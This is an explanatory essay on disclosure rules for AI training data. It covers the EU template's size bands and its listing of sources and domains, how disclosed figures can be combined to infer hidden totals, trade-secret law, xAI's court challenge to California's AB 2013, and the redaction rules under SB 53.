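Every provider covered by these rules must also publish a summary of its training data, including providers of open-source models. The AI Office described its aim in a January 2025 presentation as to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". At that stage, the AI Office (2025) listed the size of text data as a number of tokens or bytes. The final form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), uses three bands instead:

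| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

Providers give the size of the data after processing but before training, so even an exact answer would leave out repeats.

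Simply combining the bands with other figures reveals little. Heron would fall in the highest text band, which leaves the 15 to 40 trillion range unchanged. Comparisons between siblings, like the one above, can narrow a range much further, and so can the lists of sources. Providers must name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If a provider names a dataset whose full size is 300 billion tokens, its public text must total less than 10 trillion tokens (300 billion ÷ 0.03), assuming similar token counts. If it also selects the highest band, some of its text must have come from other sources, such as licensed collections, its own web crawlers or synthetic data.

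Providers must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content scraped, while small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. They don't have to disclose the amount from each domain or the mixture of sources. The domain names are probably more useful to a rival than the size bands, because finding good sources takes work that no formula can replace. But the list doesn't show which pages the developer kept.

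Leading developers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five summaries in March, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty had applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

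More companies had published summaries by July. Maynard compared 11 entries from nine providers in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Six were in the highest text band, five in the middle one and none in the lowest. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 were in the highest band along with SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. One provider, Bria, volunteered a more exact figure of up to 19.2 billion text tokens.

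The answers about sources were more informative but less complete. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six types of source in the template, including user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six questions, and Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions in prose. Nobody had audited the figures. Maynard found six more summaries that the comparison did not yet include. He warned that a missing summary doesn't necessarily mean a violation, since providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

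### Trade secrets made of public parts

A developer can own a trade secret even if rivals know every part of it. In *Imperial Chemical v. National Distillers* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a combination of publicly known elements can qualify if the combination itself is secret and gives its owner a competitive advantage. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive similarly covers information whose "precise configuration and assembly" is not generally known or easy to obtain.

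A training recipe fits this description well. Microsoft built MAI-Base-1 partly from Google's attention pattern, Nvidia's method of compressing tokens and OpenAI's tokenizer. If Microsoft had kept its choice and arrangement of these parts private, it could have claimed the combination as a trade secret. It would still have had to specify the combination and show why it was valuable, since a list of known techniques is not enough.

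The rule gives much less protection to a total that outsiders can calculate. Federal law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and it does not treat independent derivation or reverse engineering as improper. If Heron's developer published the model's active parameters and compute, it could hardly claim the token count as a secret, because a reader could find it with one division. A court cannot make a figure secret again, so a developer that wants legal protection for one has another reason to do the review before publishing.

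### xAI and California's AB 2013

The main legal test of these arguments is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, which can be given as a range, the types of data, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

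xAI sued in late 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026. MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes its claim that its trade secrets include "how much data it uses, where it sources its data", and the make-up of its datasets. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports its argument that forcing it to reveal these without compensation would be an unconstitutional taking of property. The company also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In its appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

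This claim is stronger for sources than for quantity. DataComp-LM showed how much the choice of text matters, so a hint about where to find good text could be very valuable. The complaint about vagueness is also fair, because a developer can't easily plan a safe disclosure without knowing how much detail will satisfy the state. The claim about quantity is weaker, at least for broad ranges, because xAI has since reported in its EU summary that Grok 4.5 used more than 10 trillion text tokens, and AB 2013 appears to allow a similarly broad answer.

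California replies that the summaries are factual product information, that they help people compare systems and judge their likely biases, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Supporters add that the public cannot protect its interests without basic facts. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the law to an ingredient label and point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could look inside it. A high-level summary would not have exposed that material, but when a developer names a public dataset, researchers know which collection to inspect and which models may have a problem.

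The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief in the case, that large companies control nearly all information about how AI systems work, and that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

Some researchers who favour transparency think the law requires the wrong disclosures. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a statement that a dataset contains copyrighted work is too vague to help an author, who needs to be able to find out whether a particular book is in it. They also note that no agency has a clear duty to enforce AB 2013, that penalties under the state law likely to apply are at most $2,500 per violation, and that outsiders can rarely verify a summary by testing the model. Honest disclosure can also invite copyright suits, which gives developers a reason for secrecy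 unrelated to competition.

Telling people whether single works are in the training data would also create a mosaic problem, because rivals could combine the answers. A rival could ask about 10,000 random pages from each of several websites and estimate the share of each site's pages in the training data to within about one percentage point. Limiting the number of questions, or requiring people to show that they own the work, would let authors check their own material without revealing the dataset's overall makeup to rivals.

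In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law during the case. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which courts review under a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted. He also criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the takings claim as too abstract. A before-and-after calculation, filed under seal, would have addressed this objection by showing which private figure a rival could derive.

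The ruling did not settle the case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI, though one asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported no decision as of 28 November, so the law remains in force.

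The summaries that companies have published in California contain little that an outsider could combine. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names only broad groups.

### Redactions under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, handles secrets differently. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models rather than training totals. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for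 five years.

This approach lets readers see that something is missing, and investigators can later ask for the original. But the developer decides first what to redact, and may redact too much. AB 2013 leaves developers to protect themselves by writing in general terms, so readers may not be able to tell whether anything was left out. xAI's appeal could affect both laws. LawAI warns that a ruling for the company on free speech would call SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act into question.

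Redacting a number does not help if readers can calculate it from the rest of the document. If a developer redacts a run's compute but leaves in the number of chips, the dates and the utilization, readers can still work out the compute. The review therefore has to cover the redacted version as well as the original.
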